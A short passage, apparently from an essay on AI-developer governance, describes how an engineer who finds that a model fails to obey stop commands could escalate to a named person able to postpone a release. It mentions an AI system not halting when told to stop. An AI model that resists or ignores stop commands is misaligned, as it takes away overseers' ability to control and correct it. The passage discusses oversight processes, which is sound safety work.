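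At an AI developer, an engineer who finds stop-command failures could raise them at the release meeting, raise them again if the manager moves on, and then call a named person with the power to postpone the release. The first two steps would help if the manager is tired or hasn't understood. A manager who understands the problem but has promised the board a Thursday release will refuse both times, so the person the company names has to be someone who loses nothing by postponing it.
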